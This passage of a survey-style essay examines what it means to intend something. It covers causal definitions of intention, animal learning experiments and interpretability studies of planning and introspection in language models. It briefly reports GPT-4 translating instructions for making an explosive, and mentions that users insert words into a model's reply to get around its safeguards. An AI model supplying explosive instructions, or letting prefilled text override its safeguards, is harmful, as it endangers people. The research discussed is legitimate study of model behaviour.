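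What an agent intends also depends on which variables the model includes. In one version of the trolley problem, a man diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits one person and so stops before it reaches five others. If the model has one variable for whether the person is hit and another for whether that person dies, the man intends the hit but not the death. If it has only a variable for the death, the man intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model. Anscombe's bird raises the same problem, since whoever builds the model has to decide whether "landing on the twig" and "landing in lime" are two variables or one.

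### Testing for intention by changing the world

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) extend this definition and propose a way to apply it to machines. They use causal diagrams to show how an agent's decision affects other things and how those affect what the agent values. In the lever example, one arrow runs from pressing to the food and another from the food to the rat's total. An arrow also runs from pressing to the bell, but none runs from the bell to anything else. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to something it values, so the rat can't intend to ring the bell.

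Ward and colleagues also correct a fault in the earlier definition. Suppose a program recommends videos and benefits whenever the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best result for the program, though it cannot cause this. Under the earlier definition, the program intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep. Ward and colleagues fix this by guaranteeing an outcome only in particular circumstances. The program then intends the user to watch when its recommendation affects whether the user watches, and not when the user is asleep.

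These definitions concern the intention with which an agent acts, Anscombe's third form. Ward and his colleagues think they also capture commitment, because the agent chooses a policy that covers its later decisions. But an agent that worked everything out again at every step could follow the same policy if it happened to reach the same answer each time. It would have an aim without having settled anything, like the early creatures in Bratman's series. The definitions are therefore better at identifying an agent's aim than at showing that it has a plan.

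Since we can't usually inspect an agent's beliefs and values, they add a behavioural definition. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome changes the agent's behaviour. They apply this to programs that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One program trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin in front of it, it carried on to the end of the level, so it hadn't been going there for the coin. Another program, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it. By this test, the second program intends to get the coin and the first doesn't, although both would look the same on the original levels.

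Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They instructed it to make the user say "banana", and it dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana straight away but continued when the user mentioned an apple.

In another, stranger result, GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives, since its behaviour changed once the user already knew how. Much more likely, the added sentence alerted the model to what the text was about, or made avoiding harm weigh more heavily. Guaranteeing an outcome can change what an agent believes or wants, and when it does, a change in behaviour doesn't show what the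 agent originally intended.

Experimenters who tried this with a rat would face the same difficulty. If they guarantee the food by feeding the rat, it may stop pressing the lever because it is full. If they put a dish of food beside the lever, it may stop because the sight of the food draws it away, even if it never knew that pressing brought food. Rats also often keep pressing for food when the same food is freely available in a dish. Perhaps those rats weren't pressing to get the food, or perhaps pressing has some value for them that isn't in the table.

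Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural definition agrees with the one based on beliefs and values if the agent does the best thing for its goals under *every* change we could make to its surroundings, and switches to another policy only when that policy is strictly better. But the proof assumes an agent that has goals. They acknowledge that under the behavioural definition alone, a very broad range of systems could count as having intentions.

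If a second heater keeps the room at 19 degrees, a thermostat leaves the boiler off. If we play a recording of the click it makes when it switches on, it still switches on when the room gets cold. So by the test we used for the food and the bell, the thermostat intends to warm the room but not to click. We could also write a table of values for it, with 10 for a warm room and 0 for the click.

One difference is that a thermostat adapts to very few changes. If someone cuts the wire to the boiler, the thermostat keeps switching as before. Ward and his colleagues cite a result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that an agent that does nearly the best thing under a wide enough range of changes must have an approximate model of what causes what. An animal or machine that coped with many unfamiliar obstacles would therefore be a much better candidate for beliefs about means and ends than the thermostat.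 But we would learn this from how it coped, not from the calculation. The calculation gives the right answer about the food and the bell only if the rat values food and expects pressing to bring it, and we assumed both when we filled in the table.

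## Experiments on whether animals act on knowledge of means and ends

In "The Intentionality of Animal Action" (1990), the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a way to test what we assumed about the rat and its lever. They argued that we should explain an animal's behaviour by its beliefs and desires only if the behaviour meets two criteria:

- Belief: the behaviour depends on a belief that it causes a certain outcome.
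- Desire: the behaviour depends on a current desire for that outcome.

An experimenter can test for the belief by changing whether the behaviour causes the outcome, and for the desire by making the outcome less attractive. If the animal carries on regardless, that counts against explaining its behaviour by that belief and desire. "Intentionality" in their title means aboutness, but the test is also relevant to intending, since a rat that met both criteria would be pressing because it wanted food and took pressing to be a way of getting it.

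Psychologists now call this kind of behaviour goal-directed, as Blaisdell (2017) does in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*. This use of the term is stricter than that of Rosenblueth and his co-authors, for whom correcting an error was enough.

The main rival explanation comes from Edward Thorndike's experiments with cats in the 1890s. He shut hungry cats in boxes with food in view outside. A cat would claw and bite at everything and try to squeeze out until it happened to pull the string or push the lever that opened the door. It escaped faster on later trials, but Thorndike didn't think it had understood anything. He concluded that a satisfying result strengthens the link between a situation and a response, so that the cat comes to pull the string when it is in the box. On this account, food explains how the link became strong, but the cat need not expect food when it pulls the string.

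### The receding food bowl

In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) put hungry chicks, a few days old, in a narrow alley with a food cup they had learned to eat from. For 20 of the 40 chicks, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as far, so a step toward the cup widened the gap by a step and a step away narrowed it by a step. These chicks could reach the food only by walking away from it. For the other 20, the cup moved half as far as the chick, so they could reach the food by walking toward it.

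Each chick had ten one-minute trials a day for ten days. Chicks that had to walk away reached the cup on 35% of trials if only the cup moved, and on 22% if everything they could see moved with it. The other chicks reached it on 99% and 94% of trials, respectively. Some chicks chased the cup so fast that they kept slipping and falling, so the failures weren't for lack of effort. When Hershberger switched the apparatus off on the last day, the chicks reached the cup on nearly all trials.

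Heyes and Dickinson took this result to show that a chick's approach to food fails the belief criterion. If the chicks had walked toward the cup because they believed this would get them to it, a hundred trials should have changed that belief. It seems more likely that the sight of food makes a chick walk toward it, whether or not walking brings the chick closer.

Hershberger instead thought that a chick intends to see the cup loom larger, and that its legs automatically do what normally brings this about. When the experimenter reverses the effect of walking, the chick behaves like a thermostat with its wires crossed, which heats the room more the hotter it gets. On this interpretation, the chick has an end but can't choose its means. Aquinas wouldn't have called that intention in the proper sense, since the chick doesn't relate its walking to the food.

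An agent can also know what to do and be unable to do it. People find it hard to trace a star they can see only in a mirror, even though they know the mirror reverses it. One chick, No. 3, did find a way round the problem. It succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials by facing the side wall and stepping sideways, with its head up, until a piece of shiny tape above the cup was straight in front of it. Then it lowered its head and ate. This looks a little like choosing a means, though Thorndike would have said that food had strengthened an odd way of walking. When the chick lowered its head in the wrong place, it chased the cup away like the others.

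The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff criticised the two criteria in 1995. They objected, among other things, that the chicks got the food on roughly 30% of trials, which might have been enough to maintain a belief that approaching works. Heyes and Dickinson (1995) answered in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* with the record of a single pigeon. A small visual signal had always been followed by food, and the pigeon pecked at the signal. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked. When the pigeon eventually stopped, the food came back and the pigeon started pecking again. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

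This is a good reply, at least for the pigeon. If the bird had believed that pecking brought food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief. Instead, it made the bird start pecking again. The signal probably attracted pecks whenever it predicted food. Blaisdell describes a similar result in which animals learned to approach the food tray during a tone that signalled food, even though approaching the tray cancelled the food.

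Allen and Bekoff also thought the criteria took too little account of how animals evolved and how they live. Chicks in a farmyard don't encounter bowls that move away from them at twice their own speed. Heyes and Dickinson replied that this is why such experiments are necessary. Evolution fits animals to their usual surroundings so well that their behavior there will look sensible whether or not it depends on beliefs, and we can tell the difference only where the behavior doesn't have its usual results. They seem right about the evidence, but an animal might have beliefs that it can't revise, perhaps because they have been true of its kind for millions of years. Such an animal would also fail the test.

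Allen and Bekoff also did not accept that a mental state must show itself through reasoning about means, citing a predator's "search image" of its prey and a bee's "cognitive map". Heyes and Dickinson asked how we could know that such a state is about anything *for the bee* unless it leads the bee to act in a way that makes sense given what the state is about. They agreed with Allen and Bekoff's more general point that no single experiment can refute a hypothesis. If an animal fails a test, it may lack the relevant belief or desire, or the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing.

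### Rats and spoiled food

Lever pressing is a better test than walking toward food, because a rat has to learn to do it. Edward Tolman argued in the 1930s that rats act on expectations. In an experiment that Blaisdell describes, Tolman and Honzik let rats wander through a maze for ten trials without finding any food at the end. On the eleventh trial they found some, and on the twelfth they made far fewer wrong turns. They had apparently been learning the way during the unrewarded trials. But these rats had eaten in the maze before they improved, so the food might have strengthened the correct turns, as Thorndike's account would allow.

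Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, avoided this problem by changing the value of the food while the rats had no access to the lever. They trained hungry rats to press the lever for one kind of food and also gave them another kind regardless of what they did. Then they paired one of the foods with illness to create an aversion to it. For half the rats this was the food they had pressed for, and for the other half it was the other food. When the rats got the lever back, pressing it no longer produced anything. The rats with an aversion to the food they had pressed for pressed less than the others.

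Pressing brought no food in this last test, so the rats couldn't have learned there that it now led to something nasty. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad. The other rats had an equally strong aversion to a food, so illness doesn't explain the difference. If food had only strengthened a link between the box and pressing, both groups should have pressed at the same rate.

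Later experiments trained each rat to perform two actions for different rewards. According to Blaisdell, Colwill and Rescorla trained rats to press a lever for sugar solution and pull a chain for food pellets, or the reverse. After one of the foods was made unpleasant, the rats did less of the action that had earned it and kept doing the other. Balleine and Dickinson got a similar result without making any rat ill. Their rats pressed one lever for a salty drink and another for a lemon-flavoured one, then had an hour to drink as much as they liked of one. Afterwards they pressed less on the lever that had earned that drink.

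The rats in these experiments seem to move as though they thought they could gain the end by the movement, which Aquinas said animals don't do.

It is less clear how well the rats know what they want. In most of these experiments, they have to taste the food again after the illness before they stop working for it. Similarly, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* that making rats less hungry had no detectable effect on their pressing unless they had already eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry. Heyes and Dickinson give the example that rats switched from hunger to thirst don't work harder for sugar solution unless they have previously had both the solution and the pellets while thirsty.

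Rats seem to store an estimate of how good a food is and to revise it only when they eat the food. This estimate is something like the separate end that Millikan's frog lacks. A rat's desire for pellets isn't just its hunger, because its hunger can change while the desire stays the same.

### Making the lever irrelevant

Devaluation tests the desire criterion most directly. To test the belief criterion, experimenters weaken the connection between lever and food by also delivering the food when the rat hasn't pressed. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the standard version, in which the animal then presses less. It might press less because it is full or busy eating, so Colwill and Rescorla again used a lever and a chain with different rewards. When they also gave one of the rewards for free, the rats performed the action that earned it less often, and the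 other action was unaffected.

Blaisdell notes that free food sometimes reduces both actions, as it did in an experiment by Balleine and Dickinson, but that it has a larger effect on the action that earns the same food. Balleine and Dickinson still found this difference in a final test in which they gave the rats no food, so the distraction of eating can't explain it. Rats therefore seem to be sensitive to whether pressing changes what they get, whereas Hershberger's chicks mostly weren't sensitive to whether walking did.

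### Habit

Rats do not always act on what they know about an outcome. In 1982 Christopher Adams reported that rats which had earned food with 100 lever presses pressed less after he devalued it, but rats which had earned it with 500 presses kept pressing. Psychologists call this persistence habit. The rat would refuse a pellet, yet it presses the lever that used to bring pellets. In a 1908 experiment, rats were so used to a maze that they ran into the end wall when the experimenters shortened an alley.

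Practice alone doesn't reliably produce habits. In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, Bouton (2021) reports that about 360 rewarded presses can be enough to form a habit when the lever is always available. But when pressing earned food only during a 30-second tone, rats were still sensitive to devaluation after about 1,054 rewarded presses, possibly because only half the tones brought any food. When rats could earn a reward in every tone, they formed a habit. Bouton's explanation is that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward is predictable. He also found that a change of surroundings or an unexpected reward can make a habit goal-directed again, so the rat hasn't lost its knowledge of what pressing brings.

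During a single task, an animal may do one thing out of habit and another for its outcome. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* describes mice that, after long training, kept pressing a lever for spoiled food but licked less and checked the food tray less often. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* points out that many studies found no habit even after extensive training.

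Researchers have found it surprisingly difficult to produce habits in people. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) reported five failed attempts in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, people practised for three days pressing a key that made a reward more likely. When pressing began to make the reward less likely, they cut back as much as people who had practised less. Some of the apparent successes may be mistakes. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that if an experimenter doesn't make an outcome unattractive enough, someone who still wants it will appear to be acting from habit.

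People do have habits outside the laboratory, and many habitual actions seem intentional. A man who locks his front door every morning without thinking about it locks it intentionally, and he might go on locking it for weeks after moving to a village where nobody locks their doors. So we shouldn't say that a rat lacks intentions because one of its actions fails a devaluation test, unless we are willing to say the same about the man. He could tell us what locking the door is for, but treating him differently for that reason would again make speech a requirement for having intentions.

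### Association or belief

A sceptic can accept all of these results and still deny that the rats believe anything. The sceptic can say that the rat has learned only to associate the lever with sugar, so seeing the lever makes it expect sugar, and this expectation draws it to the lever, much as the signal drew the pigeon. If the sugar is spoiled, the lever stops attracting the rat. There is good evidence that such signals affect what animals do. If a rat has learned that a tone signals food, the tone will make it press a lever for the same food more vigorously, even though the tone and the lever have never been paired.

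In 1996 Dickinson and three colleagues met this objection by training rats to push a single pole left for one food and right for another. After the researchers devalued one food, the rats pushed less in the direction that had earned it. Both pushes used the same pole, so the pole's attraction can't explain the rats' choice. The rats must have connected each food with the action that earned it.

The sceptic can then say that this connection is only an association. Hearing "salt" makes people think of pepper, though nobody believes that salt causes pepper. Perhaps the idea of pushing left makes the rat think of sugar, and if sugar has become disgusting, the rat doesn't push. Free food could also weaken the association, because sugar often arrives when the rat hasn't pushed. Heyes and Dickinson required a belief that the action *causes* the outcome, and it is doubtful that their tests can distinguish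 this belief from an association that produces the same behaviour.

Blaisdell uses a barometer to explain what a grasp of causes would add. We expect rain when a barometer falls, because low pressure causes both, but not when a child pushes the needle down. He and three colleagues tested rats on a similar problem in 2006. The rats learned that a light was sometimes followed by a tone and at other times by food, so a tone was a sign that there might be food. Some of them then discovered that pressing a new lever produced the tone. These rats looked for food less after a tone than rats that heard the same tone without causing it, as though they understood that a tone they had caused was no evidence of food.

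In 2009, Dominic Dwyer and two colleagues proposed that pressing the lever simply got in the way of going to the food tray. A comparison in the original experiment counts against this. When a noise had itself been followed by food, rats went to the tray about as often whether or not they had made the noise by pressing the lever. But an interruption might have more effect on a rat that only weakly expected food.

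Even if the rats know that pressing causes food to arrive, they may not know the food *as* their end, which Aquinas required for perfect knowledge. For that, a rat would have to know what its own pressing was for, and no lever experiment has tested this. Hegarty (2025) argues in *Practically Rational Animals* that animals are likely to be self-conscious if they can work out new means to their ends for themselves, but a rat that learns what a lever does by pressing it hasn't obviously done this.

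### Breakfast for tomorrow

The rats had to taste food while in a new state before they knew how much it was worth to them in that state. Such an animal might be bad at providing for needs it doesn't yet feel. Some birds hide seeds for the winter, but they could do this by instinct, without any idea that they will be hungry later.

In 2007 Caroline Raby, Dickinson and two colleagues put western scrub-jays in a situation that instinct was unlikely to have prepared them for. Over six mornings, each jay woke up alternately in a room with breakfast and a room without it. The breakfast was powdered nuts, which a jay can't store. One evening the jays unexpectedly got whole nuts, which they could hide in trays of sand in both rooms. They hid about three times as many in the room without breakfast. In a second experiment, one room always offered peanuts in the morning and the other offered dog kibble.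 When the jays had both foods to store in the evening, they tended to put each food in the room that didn't offer it for breakfast.

The jays had never had a chance to store food in these rooms before, so they couldn't have been rewarded with food for choosing the right one. A jay may have remembered being hungry in one room and so been inclined to store food there, but this wouldn't explain the second experiment, where it got breakfast in both rooms. Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis suggested that jays might just prefer to spread each kind of food around, and so store it where they haven't found it before. A jay with this preference would store food in the same places without planning for the next day's breakfast.

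In 2021, Piero Amodio and colleagues, including Nicola Clayton from the original team, tried to decide between the two explanations. They tested a related species, the Eurasian jay, in two experiments where a bird that planned ahead would store food in different places from one that merely made up for past shortages. The birds followed neither pattern and spread their food about evenly in both experiments. This makes it harder to be confident that jays plan, though it doesn't overturn the result with scrub-jays.

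Another experiment from 2007, by Sérgio Correia, Dickinson and Clayton, resembles the work on devaluation. Jays ate their fill of one food just before storing, but some of them would be tired of the other food by the time they recovered what they had stored. After the first trial, these birds stored more of the food they had just eaten, which they would want later, so they weren't just storing what they wanted at the time. But they had already recovered food once by then, and may have learned which food was worth storing. In 2023 Johanni Brea and colleagues built a computer model that combines associative learning with a memory of where food was stored. It reproduced the results of 28 experiments on food-storing birds with no mechanism for imagining the future.

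### Tools for later

In 2006, Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call tested five bonobos and five orangutans. The apes first learned to use a tool to get grapes out of an apparatus. Mulcahy and Call then blocked the apparatus and laid out two suitable tools and six useless ones. After a few minutes the apes had to leave the room, but they could take tools with them. When they returned an hour later, the apparatus was no longer blocked. They took suitable tools and brought them back more often than chance would predict, though some apes did much better than others. One orangutan and one bonobo also succeeded after an overnight delay of 14 hours. In a control experiment without the apparatus, apes could earn a reward just by bringing back the right tool, and they did so less often.

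An ape that keeps a tool overnight looks like a counterexample to Marcus's claim that only language makes pure intentions possible, but by taking the tool the ape has already done something to get the grapes. Marcus could say that its intention exists in what it is doing, like that of the cat hidden by the mouse hole. An ape that decided in the evening to get the grapes but went to sleep without a tool would be a better counterexample, though it is hard to see how an experimenter could identify one. Suddendorf objected instead that the apes presumably liked grapes as much in the evening as in the morning, so the experiment doesn't show that they were acting for a need they didn't yet have.

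Ravens don't use tools in the wild, or barter, so Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath thought success at either would be good evidence of a general ability to plan. In experiments they published in 2017, five ravens learned to open a box by dropping a particular stone into it. The experimenters then took the box away. An hour later, they let the ravens choose one object from a tray that held the stone and several useless things. The box came back 15 minutes after that. The ravens usually chose the stone, even when the box wouldn't come back until the next day. They also saved a token that they could later trade to a person for food, and often passed up a small treat to take the stone or the token.

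Johan Lind argued in *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018) that the stone had simply become valuable to the ravens. In his model an animal learns two sorts of value. One is v, the value of doing B in situation S, and the other is w, the value that S itself acquires. After each step, when the animal finds itself in a new situation S′, the values change as follows:

Δv(S→B) = α[u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

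Δw(S) = α[u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Here u is the inborn value of what the animal meets, such as food, and α is how fast it learns. (Lind allows the two values to change at different rates, but this example uses one rate.) Suppose food is worth 10 and α is 0.5. The first time a raven has the stone at the box and then gets food, the value of having the stone rises from 0 to 5, and the second time it rises to 7.5. Picking up the stone now leads to something worth 7.5, so the value of picking it up rises from 0 to 3.75. The useless objects never lead to food, so their value stays at 0. The raven will therefore take the stone from the tray when no box is in sight, and will prefer it to a treat worth less.

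Lind simulated the raven and ape experiments with this model, and the simulated animals chose much as the real ones had. The model shows that an animal could save the right tool without representing the occasion when it will use the tool. It doesn't show that ravens choose this way, but the useful object in these experiments had also led to food before, so the results can be explained with or without such a representation.

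In 2020, Markus Boeckle and colleagues gave New Caledonian crows a harder choice of tools. The crows saw a baited apparatus, chose among five objects five minutes later, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. The objects included tools that had been useful for other tasks, but the crows chose the one that fitted the apparatus they had seen. They can't have relied on a single stored value for each tool, because the best choice changed with the task. A crow might still have learned that a particular tool is worth taking after seeing a particular apparatus. That would take a good memory but wouldn't have to involve any thought of using the tool.

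Dickinson's method would help test whether a raven saves a stone to get the food in the box. The animals in Lind's model store how much a stone is worth, but not what it is used for. An experimenter could put a raven off the food while it was well away from both the stone and the box. A raven that worked as Lind's model describes would still take the stone the next time it had the choice, whereas one that was saving the stone to get that food should leave it on the tray.

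## Evidence of plans and goals inside language models

Experimenters can spoil a raven's food or take away its box, but they can't change only what the bird expects the stone to be good for. They can attempt something close to this in a language model by looking for an internal state that seems to represent a coming word, action or goal, changing it, and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

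A language model processes text as tokens, which are mostly words or parts of words. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list over dozens of layers. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. Researchers can train a probe, a small program that uses the activations to predict something, such as which word the model will write eight tokens later. They can also change the activations, either by patching (overwriting them with activations from another text) or by steering (adding a fixed list of numbers to them).

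A probe alone can't show that a model plans. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, imagine a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output far ahead, but the task requires no planning. Activations may also contain information that the model never uses. Hanna and Ameisen require that the model represent a later word, and that this representation cause it to write that word (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). This is still much less than a plan in Bratman's sense, since the representation may last for only one line of verse and needn't resist reconsideration.

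### Tasks inferred from examples

Early work of this kind looked for representations of tasks inside models. If a prompt lists "hot: cold", "tall: short" and "early: late", a model will usually continue "big:" with "small" without being told to give opposites. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Eric Todd and colleagues traced this to a small number of attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to a later one. They averaged each head's output over many such prompts and summed the averages. When they inserted the resulting "function vector" into a model processing a prompt with no examples, the model often gave the opposite of the word in the prompt.

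A function vector for producing opposites works on many different words, so it can't just be a stored answer. But it contains nothing about what the opposites are for. The simplest explanation is that it selects one of the many ways the model had already learned to continue a text.

### A rhyme for the end of the line

A rhyming couplet is a better place to look for an end, because a good rhyme often needs preparation. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes couplets. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the study's main example. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Before it wrote this second line, its activations at the line break already contained a component for "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that component, the model wrote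 "His hunger was a powerful habit".

The change affected both the middle of the line and its last word, as we would expect if the model had been working toward "rabbit". But the evidence consisted of a few examples from one model, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment because Anthropic doesn't release the model's internals. Maar and colleagues therefore tested 23 models that anyone can download. These ranged from one billion to 32 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

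They collected first lines ending in ten different rhymes. To steer a model from "-ing" to "-ight", for example, they calculated

steering vector = 1.5 × (average activations for "-ight" lines − average activations for "-ing" lines)

and added it at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. One model, Gemma 2 9B, normally followed a line about "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

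Maar and colleagues checked whether the middle of a line prepared for the rhyme by deleting the first line and the final word, then having the model fill in that word again. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict, and did so about as often for steered lines as for ordinary ones. They conclude that all of these models plan implicitly.

A simpler explanation of the steering is that adding the vector at "wing" may only make the model treat the first line as though it had ended in "-ight". The model would then write the sort of line that usually follows such an ending. Since "golden" is common in lines that end in "light", the model need not have picked "light" in advance. This objection applies less to Anthropic's example, because "rabbit" and "habit" both rhyme with "grab it".

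Hanna and Ameisen found less planning in the five Qwen-3 models they examined, which have up to 14 billion parameters. They first tested a very short plan, in which a model should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" because the word after it will be "accountant". The largest model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, while the two smallest always wrote "a". They found components for "accountant" that were active before the model wrote the article. Removing these components made "an" less likely, and amplifying them fivefold in cases the model had got wrong made "an" more likely. The model also chose correctly between "is" and "are" in sentences such as "there is 1 dog left". Hanna and Ameisen cite this against the possibility that the model just treats "an accountant" as one long word, since the words in these sentences are less likely to form a unit.

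With couplets, steering made the larger Qwen models end on a new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for their ordinary rhymes. But the words leading up to the new rhyme didn't make it any easier to reach. The models seemed to start the second line with little preparation, then retrieve the required sound from the earlier text near the end of the line.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show how misleading a probe can be here. They studied models from three families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In the larger ones, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break. Yet when they patched the line break with activations from a couplet on another rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme to match, in 63% of completions at the best layer. The others hardly responded unless the researchers patched the rhyme word itself. These models had the information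 at the line break and apparently didn't use it. (The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 78%.)

The papers' measurements agree more than their conclusions do. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. So most of these models can write toward a rhyme, but few seem to store the rhyme anywhere except at the word they have to rhyme with.

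### The square and the useless key

An agent has to act, not just choose a rhyming word. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move through mazes one step at a time. The model could see the whole maze, drawn in text, and was told to reach a marked square.

The model chose worse moves in larger mazes and mazes with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, so the model hadn't just learned to head for a particular corner. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key first and reached the goal every time.

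Then the researchers removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. In another maze, with two equally short routes, it took the route with a useless key about two-thirds of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the key attracted the model roughly as a signal for food attracted the pigeon that kept pecking even when pecking stopped the food from coming.

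Arghal and colleagues also used probes to reconstruct a map of the maze from the model's activations, which got about 70% of the squares right. The map was vague about walls, but on average it put the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. About 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the reconstructed map. The researchers infer that many of the model's failures came from a poor picture of the maze rather than a lack of direction toward the goal.

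This inference makes sense, but the figure overstates the case for it. In an open maze, two of the four moves often bring the agent closer to the goal, so a slightly misplaced goal can easily make a wrong move look right. The proportion was 88% in nearly open mazes and 37% in the densest ones.

Another probe was trained to predict the model's next ten moves. After the model had written out its reasoning, the probe predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. But random guessing is easy to beat, because a sensible route often continues in the same direction for several steps.

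The study's main gap is in its causal evidence. The researchers patched the model's activations to move the agent or the goal, but patching a single layer where the probes had read the map had no effect. The model's choice of move changed only when they patched all the layers at once, either at the tokens that described the maze or just before the move. Patching the description tokens at every layer is much like giving the model a different maze. The study therefore shows that information about the goal and the coming moves is present, but not that the model uses the particular states the probes read.

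### "Did you mean to say that?"

Researchers can also look for an intention by asking about it afterwards. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) asked Claude models what word came to mind when they read a sentence. Before a model could answer, he wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", into its reply. When he then asked whether the model had meant to say the word, it normally answered that the word was an accident.

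Next he altered the model's earlier activations. To isolate a pattern associated with bread, he recorded the activations that "Tell me about bread" produced and subtracted the average for a hundred other words. He then added this pattern to the activations from before "bread" appeared in the reply. The model now often accepted that it had meant to say "bread", and sometimes invented a reason why bread had come to mind.

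Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It did not appear when he added the pattern only after the word, in the question asking whether the model had meant it. He also checked that the models could still copy out the original sentence, so the pattern hadn't replaced what they were reading.

These models' answers depend on what was in their activations before the word appeared, information that their replies alone don't provide. The simplest mechanism Lindsey proposes is a consistency check, in which the model compares the word in its reply with what its earlier activations made likely, and denies having intended the word if they don't match. The models may therefore not have anything like Anscombe's practical knowledge. Such a check would be useful because users sometimes insert words into a model's reply to get around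 its safeguards.

Lindsey calls the earlier state an "intention", in quotation marks, and describes it as the model's prediction of what it would say. People can predict an action without intending it, as when a student says he is going to fail an exam. When a language model writes its own reply, it chooses each token from its predictions, so the same state is both a prediction of the reply and part of what produces it. The experiment shows that the model can consult that state later, but not whether the state was an intention or only a prediction.

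The experiment also has practical limits. Lindsey used only one or a few wordings of the question, the added pattern might represent more than just "bread" to the model, and such interference doesn't occur in ordinary use.

### Words a model is ready to use

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reported a more general way to find states that a model can put into words. They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer ℓ they calculated

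J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the activations in layer ℓ at token t, and h_final,t′ is the activations in the last layer at the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in h_ℓ,t would change h_final,t′, and E is an average over many tokens in a thousand texts. Since the last layer determines what the model writes, J_ℓ can turn any activations into a ranked list of the words they make the model more likely to say, now or later. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens.

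The researchers picked out these states by whether the model could express them, so the states somewhat resemble the rational impressions of the Stoics, though the study didn't test for anything like assent. Surprisingly, the states also affected the model's reasoning when it didn't express them. When the model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the component for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this sort, such swaps produced the matching new answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

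Swapping the middle step took effect at an earlier layer than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it computes "eight". This counts against the objection that the "ant" component simply has some "six" mixed into it.

In another couplet from the study, the first line was "The soldier marched into the night". The lens showed "fight" before the model had begun the second line, "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". Both words rhyme with "night", so the researchers had changed the word the model was heading for, not just the sound it was trying to match, and "coming" became "morning" to fit the new word. This is a good example of backward planning, though it is only one couplet.

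Gurnee and colleagues also found something close to a decision. They gave the model a record of choices between A and B in which the last choice was A, and told the model that the outcome had made it happy or sad. They asked it to consider whether to repeat the choice or switch, and to answer with one letter. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad one, and swapping these components reversed the choice. The model therefore represented what to do before it answered, and this representation determined its answer.

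What the lens shows may still be only a step in a calculation. While the model worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers, and nobody would call 42 an intention. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda prefers the plainer term "working memory". In his commentary, one of three in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), he reports that he and two students reproduced the central findings on the openly available model Qwen 3.6 27B.

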